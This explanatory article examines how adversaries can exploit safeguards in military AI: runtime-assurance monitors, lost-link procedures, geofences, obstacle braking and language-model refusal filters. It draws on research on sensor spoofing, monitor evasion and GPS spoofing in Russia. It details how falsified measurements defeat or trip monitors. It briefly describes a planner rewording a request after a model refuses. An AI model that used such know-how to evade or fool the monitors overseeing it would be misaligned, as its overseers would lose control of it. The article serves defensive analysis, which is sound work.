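# How enemies can exploit the monitoring and control layers of military AI

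## What monitoring and control layers does military AI have?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or judgement, such as steering a drone, finding a vehicle in a video feed or summarising intelligence reports. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Nobody can predict everything such a model will do, so armed forces add parts that watch it and can stop it. A *control layer* is any part of a system that can limit, pause, redirect or stop what the AI does. A *monitor* is the part that watches inputs, behaviour or outputs and determines whether a control layer should act. A *trigger* is the condition that makes the monitor act. The system often then switches to a simpler behaviour, such as flying back to base, called a *fallback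 mode*.

Engineers built most of these layers to catch accidents. In war, an enemy can study them and may find it cheaper to trigger a drone's safeguards than to shoot the drone down. A *forced stop* is a halt, refusal or loss of function that an enemy causes in this way. What an enemy can gain from a forced stop depends on which layers the system has, what triggers each one and what the system does next.

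### Weapons and staff tools

AI that steers or aims a weapon works inside a physical loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes the loop: sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and new measurements inform the next decision. A mistake becomes movement almost at once and may leave the machine unable to continue its original plan.

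AI that advises military staff produces text, rankings or marks on a map, and its mistakes affect the battlefield only if people act on them. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write prose and code, are mostly used this way. According to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model (the most capable general-purpose kind) inside an autonomous weapon.

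The line between advisory software and a weapon system is not always clear. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile delivers the force. If a crew fires at whatever the software lists, the software is in effect choosing the targets, even if it is described as advisory.

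The table sets out the layers on both kinds of system.

| Control layer | What the monitor checks | What happens at the trigger | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and anomaly checks | Whether sensors agree with each other, and whether inputs resemble those the model met in training | The system drops the suspect input or enters a fallback mode | Vehicles, weapons, data feeds for staff tools |
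| Runtime assurance | How close the vehicle is to a safety limit | A simpler, verified controller takes over | Vehicles and weapons |
| Limits of area and time | Position and clock, against bounds that a commander sets | The weapon ends its attack or turns back | Weapons |
| Lost-link procedure | Time since the last valid signal from the operator | The vehicle waits, climbs, returns or lands | Uncrewed vehicles |
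| Human approval and abort | The target and the situation, as a person sees them | The attack does not start, or it ends | Weapons and staff tools |
| Refusal rules and filters | The content of a request or an answer | The model declines, or a filter blocks the text | Language models |
| Logs | Nothing at the time; they store inputs, decisions and faults | Investigators correct or withdraw the system later | Both |
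| Remote disabling | A command from whoever holds the switch | The system stops working | Both |

A language model learns to refuse certain requests during training, when developers reward it for declining them. This behavior is spread across the model's weights, so nobody can simply switch it off. A filter is a separate program that screens the text going into or coming out of the model, and its owner can adjust it within hours. Military users often control neither the training nor the filter, because a commercial vendor trained the model and runs the filter.

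### Runtime assurance, step by step

*Runtime assurance* is a design in which a monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a verified fallback when the machine nears a safety limit. It lets engineers use a learned model they cannot prove safe in a machine that must stay within hard limits.

The unverified controller, such as a neural network that flies a drone, issues many commands a second. Before each command reaches the motors, the monitor predicts where it would take the drone over the next moment and compares the result with the trigger. The monitor lets the command through if the prediction is acceptable; otherwise it blocks the command and switches to the fallback, a controller simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, which might only brake and hover. Once the drone is well clear of the limit, the monitor returns control to the network or waits for an operator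 to do so.

The monitor has to trigger the fallback before the drone reaches the limit, because the fallback needs room to work. It must therefore keep the drone within a smaller set of safe states, those from which the fallback can still keep it safe. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary that it must not cross, and the fallback can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v²/2a, or 50 metres. A half-second delay in switching adds 10 metres, and a possible error of 15 metres in the drone's estimate of its position adds another 15, so the fallback has to take over 75 metres short of the boundary. If the possible position error grows to 100 metres, the fallback has to take over 160 metres short, which shrinks the area in which the AI may fly.

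The US Air Force has used this structure on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

In such a design, engineers prove that the monitor and the fallback together keep the system within its limit, assuming the sensor readings are accurate. The proof does not cover the AI's other choices, so a drone can stay inside its boundary while its recognition software selects the wrong vehicle.

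### One sortie from launch to return

In a hypothetical mission, a brigade sends an armed drone to look for rocket launchers behind a front line. The day before, a planner asks a language model to summarize two hundred reports about the area. Because many of the reports describe killing, the model may refuse, or a filter may withhold part of the answer. The planner then rewords the request, tries another tool or reads the reports unaided.

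An operator loads a search area, a ninety-minute window, a description of the permitted targets and a route home. The drone runs its self-checks on the launcher and will not take off if its compass and gyroscopes disagree by more than a set amount. In the air, runtime assurance keeps it above the terrain and inside the search area. The navigation monitor continuously compares the satellite position with the position the drone computes from its own motion. A large gap suggests a broken receiver or *spoofing*, in which someone sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. The drone then falls back on its motion sensors, whose error grows over time.

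Twenty minutes in, the radio link drops. A hill may be blocking the signal, or the enemy may be *jamming* it, drowning it out so that the receiver cannot use it. The drone's software cannot always distinguish the two. Its *lost-link procedure*, the actions an uncrewed vehicle takes when it loses contact with its operator, might have it climb and circle for three minutes before heading home. In this example, the link comes back during the second minute and the search resumes.

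The recognition software now marks a launcher and attaches a confidence score. The drone reports the launcher only if the score exceeds a set threshold. The operator then sees the image and approves or declines the attack. After approving, the operator can still abort, for instance if a bus comes into view, and the drone ends the attack by itself if the launcher leaves the permitted area. On the way back, a low battery can cut the route short. If the drone comes down in enemy territory, a remote command or an automatic timer may erase its software. After a normal landing, technicians copy the logs, which they can use to find out why the link monitor reacted when it did.

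### Errors, failures and attacks

At each of those points the drone might have stopped for no good reason. A *false alarm* is a trigger without a real danger, and a *miss* is a real danger that sets off no trigger. Making a given monitor more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up because monitors check so often. A monitor that checks every second makes 7,200 checks in a two-hour flight. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of at least one during the flight is about 51 per cent. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, which removes most false alarms but delays the response to a real danger.

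The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. A *fail-safe* system stops or becomes harmless when something goes wrong, like a missile that disarms itself when it loses its target. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing an acceptable part of its mission. A drone that loses satellite navigation but keeps filming with its weapon locked is fail-operational for reconnaissance and fail-safe for attack. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a ship's automatic gun shuts down during a missile attack and leaves the crew less protected.

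Having many layers is a form of *defence in depth*, in which one safeguard can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on the layers failing independently. In the imagined drone, the area limit, the runtime assurance monitor and the route home all use the same position estimate, so one bad estimate can make all three fail at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

Security specialists classify deliberate interference by its aim. An *availability attack* is meant to stop a system from working, for example by jamming a drone's radio so that it flies home. An *integrity attack* is meant to make the system do the wrong thing, for example by spoofing the drone's position so that it strikes the wrong place. A control layer can turn an integrity attack into an availability attack. If false data sets off a monitor that ends the mission, the monitor prevents a wrongful strike,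 but the enemy has still put the drone out of action for the day.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It prohibits neither, contrary to a number of news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. It also does not require a person to approve each shot. Its central phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service interprets as calling for human decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon that may then operate on its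 own. Designers may therefore leave out the operator's approval in the imagined sortie, but the result would be an autonomous weapon and would normally need permission from senior officials.

Several of the directive's provisions correspond to layers in the table. Testing must give confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. When the link is down, it can only end the engagement. Operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions, and feedback on the system's status. Designers must protect the system against tampering and make any AI resilient to "adversarial attacks and spoofing". After a software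 change, testers must confirm that critical safety features work as well as before.

Senior officials also review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures the department expects from an enemy change substantially. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

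The directive's glossary defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" and lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes. By the Pentagon's definition, a drone that an enemy tricks into going home has failed. But the directive's call to minimise failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That leaves much room for judgement, and the directive sets no figure for how often a safeguard may stop a weapon unnecessarily.

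It also does not cover unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes the planner's language model and would exclude the same drone without its warhead.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is broader and covers AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies. It requires all such AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed, which amounts to a general requirement for monitors and control layers. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions, so a system that stops whenever something unexpected happens would not be robust. The memorandum also treats integrity and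 availability, along with confidentiality, as the aims of AI security.

One clause of the memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The government itself may keep an off switch. The background is a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over its safeguards. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026, after it rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

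The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for an update to the directive's definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. The evidence is indirect: on 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 directive's senior review as the current requirement. Wood and Hamilton want reviews to run alongside development because they think the present ones lag behind the technology. The Pentagon may have issued a new version since 23 September, or have one it has not released. As far as is known, the 2023 text remains in force.

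Congress may put more of these controls into law. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would, Liang reports, require the Pentagon to equip autonomous weapons with a means of human intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give those in charge adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how the weapons selected their targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. That summer, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the bill, and the House version gave the Pentagon more latitude.

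Allied rules use different words for similar ideas. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, lists three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, including the American phrase about human judgement. Since 2022, British policy has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. One of them, governability, requires AI applications to allow for suitable interaction between people and machines, for the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and for steps such as disengagement or deactivation when a system behaves in unintended ways. It closely follows a principle that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 and later wrote into Directive 3000.09. Both principles apply to staff tools as well as weapons, although the directive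 covers only weapons. NATO's principles include no equivalent of the American reviews, and they leave each member state to decide what a drone should do when it loses its link.

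## Why can a safeguard be turned against the force that relies on it?

A lost-link procedure sends a drone home when it loses its radio signal, whatever the cause. Other layers that can stop a weapon work in a similar way. They respond to a measurement, such as a lost signal, a gap between two position estimates or a shape that looks like a white flag, rather than to the danger it is meant to indicate. Anyone who can produce the measurement can therefore stop the weapon. A force that adds such a layer to its weapons gives its enemy this option too, though the enemy may find it hard to use or not worth using.

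### Rules that an enemy can exploit

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) applied an early version of this argument to surrender. The laws of war forbid attacks on troops who have surrendered, so an autonomous weapon should stop attacking when it recognises a surrender. If it cannot tell a real surrender from a feigned one, enemy troops can signal surrender whenever the weapon comes within reach and resume fighting once it has moved on. Even if the weapon caught one such trick, it would need strong grounds for treating the same unit's next signal as false before attacking. That requires judging intentions, which Sparrow considered much harder than recognising the signal. A person who had to approve each attack might spot the trick, but an enemy could then stop the weapon from attacking by cutting its link to that person.

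The laws of war prohibit *perfidy*, the abuse of legal protection to harm an enemy who respects it, such as feigning surrender in order to attack. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, extends the problem to machines that deceive other machines. In its opening scenario, a column of uncrewed vehicles transmits the codes of a medical convoy. The defenders' software classifies it as protected and withholds fire, and the column then releases armed drones. The paper describes a "compliance paradox", in which the more faithfully a military builds its AI to respect protected status, the more an unscrupulous enemy can exploit it. An enemy can also probe a system that always applies the same rule, learn how it reacts and repeat the trick on a large scale. The paper concludes that existing law already prohibits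 such deception, but its definition covers only deception that ends in harm to people. It would not cover an enemy who fakes a protected signal merely to send a drone home, though other rules on protected emblems might.

The same reasoning applies to rules unrelated to the law. *Behavioural hacking* means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to make it act in a certain way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations*, a paper written for talks in 2017 by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists it alongside computer intrusion and false data as a threat to autonomous weapons. The paper also points out that weapons running the same code share any weakness in it. An enemy who discovers what makes one drone turn back may therefore be able to turn back the whole fleet.

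Removing these layers would not necessarily make a force safer, since a monitor that ends a mission because of false position data may also prevent a wrongful strike. Rules about surrender and medical vehicles are different, because a weapon that ignored all such signals would be immune to fake ones. But it would also attack people who had really surrendered, so a force can remove this vulnerability only by breaking the law.

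### Error rates and enemies

When designers set a monitor's sensitivity, they trade false alarms against misses. Suppose a navigation monitor measures the gap between two position estimates. In normal flight the gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a typical receiver fault adds 30 metres. If the alarm goes off at 20 metres, about 2 per cent of normal readings trigger it, and it misses about 16 per cent of faulty ones. If it goes off at 10 metres, the false alarm rate rises to about 16 per cent and the miss rate falls to about 2 per cent.

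These rates assume that faults arise by chance, but an enemy can choose the size of the gap. An enemy can make the drone turn back by creating a 60-metre gap, which sets off the 20-metre alarm almost every time, or mislead it by adding 5 metres, which the monitor misses 93 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the small deceptions, but it would also make the drone easier to stop.

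A formula in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) makes the assumption about chance visible. Engineers calibrate a monitor on n recorded faults and aim for a miss rate of δ. The probability that it misses a fault in use is then at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′)

The second term allows for the limited number of recordings. The third is the total variation distance between the recorded faults and the faults in the field, which is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. With 99 recorded faults and a target of 5 per cent, the bound is 6 per cent if the two distributions match. An enemy who causes a fault unlike any of the recorded ones can raise the third term to 1. The bound then exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing, although the monitor may still catch the fault.

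*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of a new monitor for a self-driving system, with 108 runs per method and randomised faults in the mission commands. The system completed more missions with this monitor than with safeguards that looked only at immediate driving risk. This is good evidence about how the monitor handles mistakes by planning software, but weak evidence about how it would handle an enemy, who would look for whichever fault it handles worst.

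### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon has five layers, each of which can stop a mission by itself and wrongly stops 2 per cent of sound missions. If the mistakes are independent, a sound mission gets past all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. If an enemy can trip one of the layers 60 per cent of the time, the share of sound missions that go ahead falls to 0.98⁴ × 0.40, or about 37 per cent. The other four layers work as well as before, but they cannot override the fifth. If the enemy can do the same to a second layer, the share falls to about 15 per cent.

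The enemy can also choose which layer to attack. If it has a one-in-ten chance of finding a practical way to trip any given layer, its chance of finding a way to trip at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

Forces accept these drawbacks because layers sharply reduce misses. Suppose there are five layers and each misses 10 per cent of real faults. A fault gets through only if all five miss it, and if they fail independently, the probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Designers could require two layers to agree before a stop, so that an enemy could not force one by triggering a single layer, but about 46 faults in 100,000 would then get through instead of one.

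### Layers that share evidence

The one-in-100,000 figure holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose all five layers read the same position sensor, and in 1 per cent of faulty missions the sensor is wrong in a way that makes everything look normal. All five layers then miss the fault. The overall chance of a miss is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about one in 100, which is a thousand times higher than the original figure. If an enemy can corrupt the sensor at will, the 1 per cent approaches 100 per cent, and the five layers provide no protection.

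The fallback can fail along with the monitors. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the decision to allow a command and the assumptions behind the fallback.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured this kind of failure in a simulated electricity grid. A language model or other program asks to let solar plants export more power, and a monitor uses a physical model of the grid to check that voltages will stay within limits. Both rely on the same data from the solar plants. With accurate data, the monitor approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests. When an attacker falsified the data in a way that the monitor's error tests did not detect, the monitor approved 95 per cent. Asking the plants for fresh readings barely helped, because the attacker could falsify those too.

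Making the monitor stricter led it to reject many safe requests. With a safety margin of 0.5 per cent, it approved 71 per cent of unsafe requests under attack and rejected 51 per cent of safe ones when there was no attack. A 1 per cent margin cut unsafe approvals to 22 per cent, but the monitor then rejected every safe request. Checks against four electricity meters outside the attacker's reach worked much better, approving about 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejecting 22 per cent of safe ones. But increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen raised the share of safe requests rejected from 11 to 37 per cent, because a small error in any one meter could block a request. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, so false rejections would probably be rarer in normal use.

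### How many false channels a monitor can tolerate

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves exactly how much independent evidence a monitor needs in one setting, a mobile-phone network. A learned program balances the load between the network's cells, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the load nears a limit. Many of the measurements come from handsets, which an enemy may own. In the theorem, the enemy can make up to q measurement channels report anything and can also influence the learned program. The monitor has no list of these channels.

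The theorem applies to monitors that intervene only when needed, leaving the learned program in control while the system is truly clear of the limit. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against every attack of this size if and only if one can ignore any 2q channels and still determine from the rest whether the system is safe.

A drone with two position receivers shows why the number is 2q and not q. Suppose an enemy can corrupt one receiver, so q is 1. One receiver places the drone a kilometre inside its permitted area, and the other places it beyond the boundary. Ignoring either one leaves a clear answer, but there is no way to tell from the readings which one to ignore. The drone fails the theorem's test because ignoring two receivers leaves none. A drone with three receivers passes because ignoring any two leaves one that still gives a position. In flight, the false reading stands out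 because the other two receivers agree.

More generally, if an enemy can corrupt q channels, two conflicting accounts can both fit the same readings, each with a different set of q channels presumed false. Together, these sets can include 2q channels, and only a channel outside both can rule out one of the accounts. A drone with simple position receivers therefore needs three to withstand one false receiver and five to withstand two. If a single spoofed signal can deceive all three receivers, q is 3, not 1, and the third receiver adds no protection.

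*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) covers the case in between. If the sensors still determine a system's state after the loss of any q of them, but not always after the loss of 2q, false readings can leave a finite list of possible states, like the drone's two positions. If the sensors still determine the state after the loss of any 2q, only the true state remains.

In symbols, the system and its measurements follow

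xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ + aₖ

where xₖ is the state of the system at step k, uₖ the commands, wₖ outside disturbances, yₖ the measurements, vₖ their noise and aₖ the enemy's falsifications, which affect at most q channels. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how commands change it and what each channel measures. Another matrix, H, picks out what matters for safety: the system is safe while no entry of Hx exceeds a set limit in size. For any group Γ of channels, let N(Γ) be the set of differences between two states that the channels outside Γ would never reveal. The condition is

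N(Γ) ⊆ ker H for every Γ with 2q channels

where ker H contains the differences that H turns into zero, which are those with no effect on safety. In other words, anything the remaining channels cannot show must be irrelevant to safety. With two receivers, Γ contains both, so N(Γ) includes a shift across the boundary. With three, one receiver always remains, and N(Γ) contains only the zero difference.

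Because of H, the monitor does not have to determine the whole state. A drone that must stay west of a line needs a reliable east–west position but not a reliable altitude. Al-Eryani's example network has six cells and eight channels. Its monitor can tolerate one false channel if every cell's load matters for safety, two if only one cell's load matters, and three if only the total load matters.

### Losing safety or losing availability

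When the condition fails, the readings can fit both a safe state and an unsafe one, and no amount of computing power can distinguish them. The monitor must then give up some safety or some availability. Al-Eryani simulated the same attack on several monitors in a network with a safe limit of 1.

| How the monitor decides | Highest level reached (limit 1) | When the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
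| Accepts one possible state, which the enemy can select | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits a single estimate to all the readings | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Stops whenever the possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Stops when the worst possible state passes the trigger | 0.580 | Step 13 |

Stopping at any disagreement kept the system furthest from the limit but took control from the learned program after only five steps. Going by the worst possible state let the program run until step 13. Al-Eryani proves that, with noiseless measurements, this rule always keeps the system safe, even when the theorem's condition fails. Fitting a single estimate also kept the system within the limit in this run, but it has no such guarantee.

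A monitor can therefore always protect safety by assuming the worst. What it loses without enough independent channels is availability, because the worst possible state can look dangerous all the time and keep the system in its fallback permanently. Al-Eryani extends this result to noise of limited size. The learned program can then keep control throughout its normal range if and only if

γ ≥ 2v̄ / (τ − τ₀)

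Here γ measures how clearly the channels reveal a difference that matters for safety when the 2q channels whose loss would most obscure it are ignored. The noise is bounded by v̄, the monitor intervenes at level τ, and the normal range ends at τ₀. In the example network, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20. A noise bound of 0.03 makes the right-hand side 0.6, so the condition holds. A noise bound of 0.1 makes it 2, so the condition fails and an enemy can make the monitor intervene unnecessarily.

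### Real conditions and authentic messages

Even when a system's measurements are perfect, an enemy can still stop it by creating the dangerous condition for real. Al-Eryani's "truthful adversary" owns phones and uses them to generate genuine traffic, so every message is authentic and every report is true. Cryptographic checks can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not who caused the condition it reports. The monitor measures the load correctly and hands over to the fallback as designed, so an enemy who can push the load to the trigger point can force the switch. In a simulation, the fallback kept the network safe against two extra sessions per period but not against five, which added more load than it had the capacity to offset.

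An enemy can trigger a safeguard by creating the condition it is designed to detect. When a jammer cuts a drone's radio link, for example, the lost-link monitor correctly detects the loss. Sparrow discusses a weapon that may attack only forces that are firing at the time. Enemy troops would soon learn to hold their fire when it was near, which, unlike feigned surrender, would be entirely ethical. Even a sincere surrender can take troops out of the fight only temporarily. An autonomous weapon probably cannot take prisoners, and Sparrow argues that if no soldiers are near enough to do so, the troops it spared would be within their rights to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time.

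Actually creating the condition that triggers a safeguard can disadvantage an enemy more than faking it. Troops who hold their fire give up the chance to shoot, and Sparrow notes that a weapon able to suppress enemy fire by loitering nearby would have significant military value. But it would be no use against units moving into position without firing.

### From phone networks to drones

Al-Eryani's theorem concerns a simplified, linear model of a mobile network, and its "if and only if" holds when measurements are noiseless. With noise, a monitor that intervenes only when needed still requires enough independent channels, but they no longer guarantee safety. The "only if" half also assumes that the learned program, under the enemy's influence, can steer the system into an unsafe state that the channels fail to reveal. This assumption failed in 5 of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani examined.

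Other simplifications make the theorem's enemy weaker or stronger than a real one. This enemy always corrupts the same channels, and one who switched between channels could defeat some systems that pass the test. But the attack used in the proof requires exact knowledge of the system. When Al-Eryani introduced errors into the enemy's model, the attack became detectable in 76 per cent of trials with a 0.5 per cent error and in 92 per cent with a 1 per cent error.

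A flight experiment suggests that the central idea also applies to aircraft. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) flew a small drone inside a six-metre square. The drone had two sets of position and velocity readings, and the researchers falsified a position reading in one set. An ordinary safety filter, which adjusts unsafe commands, let the drone leave the square under three of four patterns of false data. The new filter permits only commands that are safe for every state consistent with the readings, and brought the drone back inside.

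The experiment was a first step, since software copied the first set of readings to make the second and also generated the false data. The proof that the filter keeps the drone safe assumes that a safe command always exists. Tan and colleagues programmed the filter to command zero velocity when it cannot find one. The drone then hovers, which should keep it inside its boundary but also gives an enemy who wants it out of the fight a way to stop it.

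## Can an enemy trip a safeguard by feeding its sensors false information?

### False airport positions in Russia

Software generated the false readings in Tan and colleagues' flight experiment, but radio signals have also caused false readings on ordinary phones in central Moscow. In 2016, Muscovites complained that their navigation apps went wrong near the Kremlin. *The Kremlin Eats GPS for Breakfast* (Rothrock, 2016) describes how the blogger Grigory Bakunov circled the Kremlin for three hours that October with a backpack full of satellite receivers. During the interference, the receivers showed their location as Vnukovo airport, about 30 kilometres away.

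Bakunov suspected that the Kremlin was using an airport safety rule to stop drones. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had introduced *geofencing*, software that uses a drone's satellite position to keep it out of restricted areas such as airports. A DJI drone that received the false airport position would either land and refuse to take off again or stop at the edge of the supposed airport. Bakunov's experiment did not test this theory, because he had no drone in the backpack.

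*Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a report by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates conflict and security, examines ship records from January 2013 to November 2018 for signs of false satellite navigation signals. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, which they get from satellite navigation, to avoid collisions. If a ship at sea reports that it is at an airport, either its equipment is faulty or it has received a false signal. C4ADS compared each suspect track with those of other ships to rule out faults. It found 9,883 instances, on 1,311 vessels, of a ship falsely reporting that it was at a civilian airport, the first in February 2016. Earlier public reports had put the number of affected ships at no more than about 450.

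Each instance is one position report, so a single transmitter can cause many instances. The method also works only where there are ships. More than 94 per cent of the events were near Gelendzhik, Sochi and Saint Petersburg, and C4ADS warns that heavy shipping near the first two may explain part of this concentration. The count shows that the practice was widespread and lasted for years, but not how often anyone used it against drones.

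C4ADS inferred the purpose of the spoofing from its pattern. Every false position it found in Russia and Crimea was at a civilian airport, although almost any false position would have confused a ship. Brief episodes in Arkhangelsk, Vladivostok and Kerch nearly all coincided with visits by President Putin. C4ADS concluded that the evidence supported the geofencing theory, but it documented no case of a false airport position bringing down a drone. *The Subtle Importance of GPS* (2026), a note from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, states that Putin's security detail carried out spoofing in June 2017 to protect him from drones. The note does not explain how this became known, and the laboratory's Todd Humphreys had contributed to the C4ADS report, so the two sources are not fully independent. The purpose is fairly well supported, but the effect on drones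 is still undocumented.

The signals also disrupted everyone nearby. At least 7,910 of the instances occurred outside Russian territorial waters, and Russian-flagged ships were among the worst affected. A force that broadcasts a false trigger may likewise stop its own drones.

### What happened to the no-fly zones

DJI has since dropped the rule that the Kremlin apparently exploited. It turned its no-fly zones into warning zones in Europe in early 2024, and DJI (2025) announced the same change for the United States from 13 January 2025. In November, DJI began extending the change to all remaining countries. An updated drone that receives a false airport position should now warn its pilot instead of landing.

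DJI explained the change by citing the principle that operators are responsible for where they fly, and did not present it as a response to spoofing. The company maintains that the system was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce restrictions. The change removed the forced stop, but it also removed some protection, because a careless pilot can now ignore the warning and fly into a real airport's airspace. It also doesn't correct the drone's position, so a false signal can still send the drone off course.

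Armed forces have less freedom to replace a limit with a warning, because Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to operate within the limits their commanders set. False position data that appears to put a weapon outside its permitted area can therefore still stop an attack.

### Phantom obstacles on a simulated road

An enemy can also trip a safeguard by feeding false information to the sensors that detect obstacles. Many self-driving vehicles use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated a car with two common safety controllers. The first, automatic emergency braking, brakes hard if the time to collision (the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by the closing speed) falls below 1.2 seconds. The second, adaptive cruise control, keeps the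 car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front.

Both controllers receive a list of detected objects, not the laser data. The researchers first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each with accurate lists. They then repeated the scenarios with lists containing the kinds of errors that earlier research had linked to physical attacks on lidar.

| Error in the list of objects | Result |
|---|---|
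| A phantom obstacle appears on a motorway | Emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of runs, with no collisions |
| The car ahead vanishes for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway | Collisions in 27.3 per cent of runs |
| Obstacles seem closer than they are | 46.2 per cent more emergency braking |
| Obstacles flicker in and out of the list | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4 per cent of runs |

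In 72.6 per cent of the false stops, the phantom obstacle that caused the stop was present for less than 0.3 seconds. The researchers required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard, which reduced false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. If the reduction applied evenly to the motorway runs, the rate there would fall from 41.8 to about 15 per cent. But the car must also wait three frames before braking hard for a real obstacle. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers up to 9 metres in that time.

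Another safeguard slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable. Collisions with vanishing cars fell from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent of motorway runs, but average travel time rose by 6.8 per cent. An enemy who could no longer make such a vehicle brake hard might still be able to slow it.

The exact rates warrant some caution because parts of the paper contradict each other. In the runs without errors, the shortest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, so emergency braking should never have started, but it did in 6.1 per cent of them. The paper also gives the hardest braking in those runs as 6.0 metres per second squared, but later reports that 4.8 per cent of baseline events exceeded 6.5.

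The mechanism should carry over to any military vehicle that brakes automatically for obstacles, such as an uncrewed supply truck, but the percentages should not. Ganiuly and colleagues wrote the errors straight into the list of objects, so 41.8 per cent is the chance that the car brakes once a phantom is on the list. The study did not test how often an enemy could put one there. The simulated car also had no defences against false detections, whereas a military vehicle might check its lidar against radar or cameras.

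The risks of stopping differ too. On a motorway, the main danger is a collision from behind. A supply truck that stops on a road within range of enemy artillery may be destroyed, so its commander might prefer a less sensitive brake and accept more collisions. The study is even less relevant to weapons in flight, most of which have no reason to brake for obstacles.

### Restraint as a trigger

Some weapons may one day have safeguards that respond to people and symbols. Galliott and Scholz proposed in 2018 that AI in weapons should at least prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who are surrendering. They anticipated the objection that an enemy could fool the software or abuse the protection.

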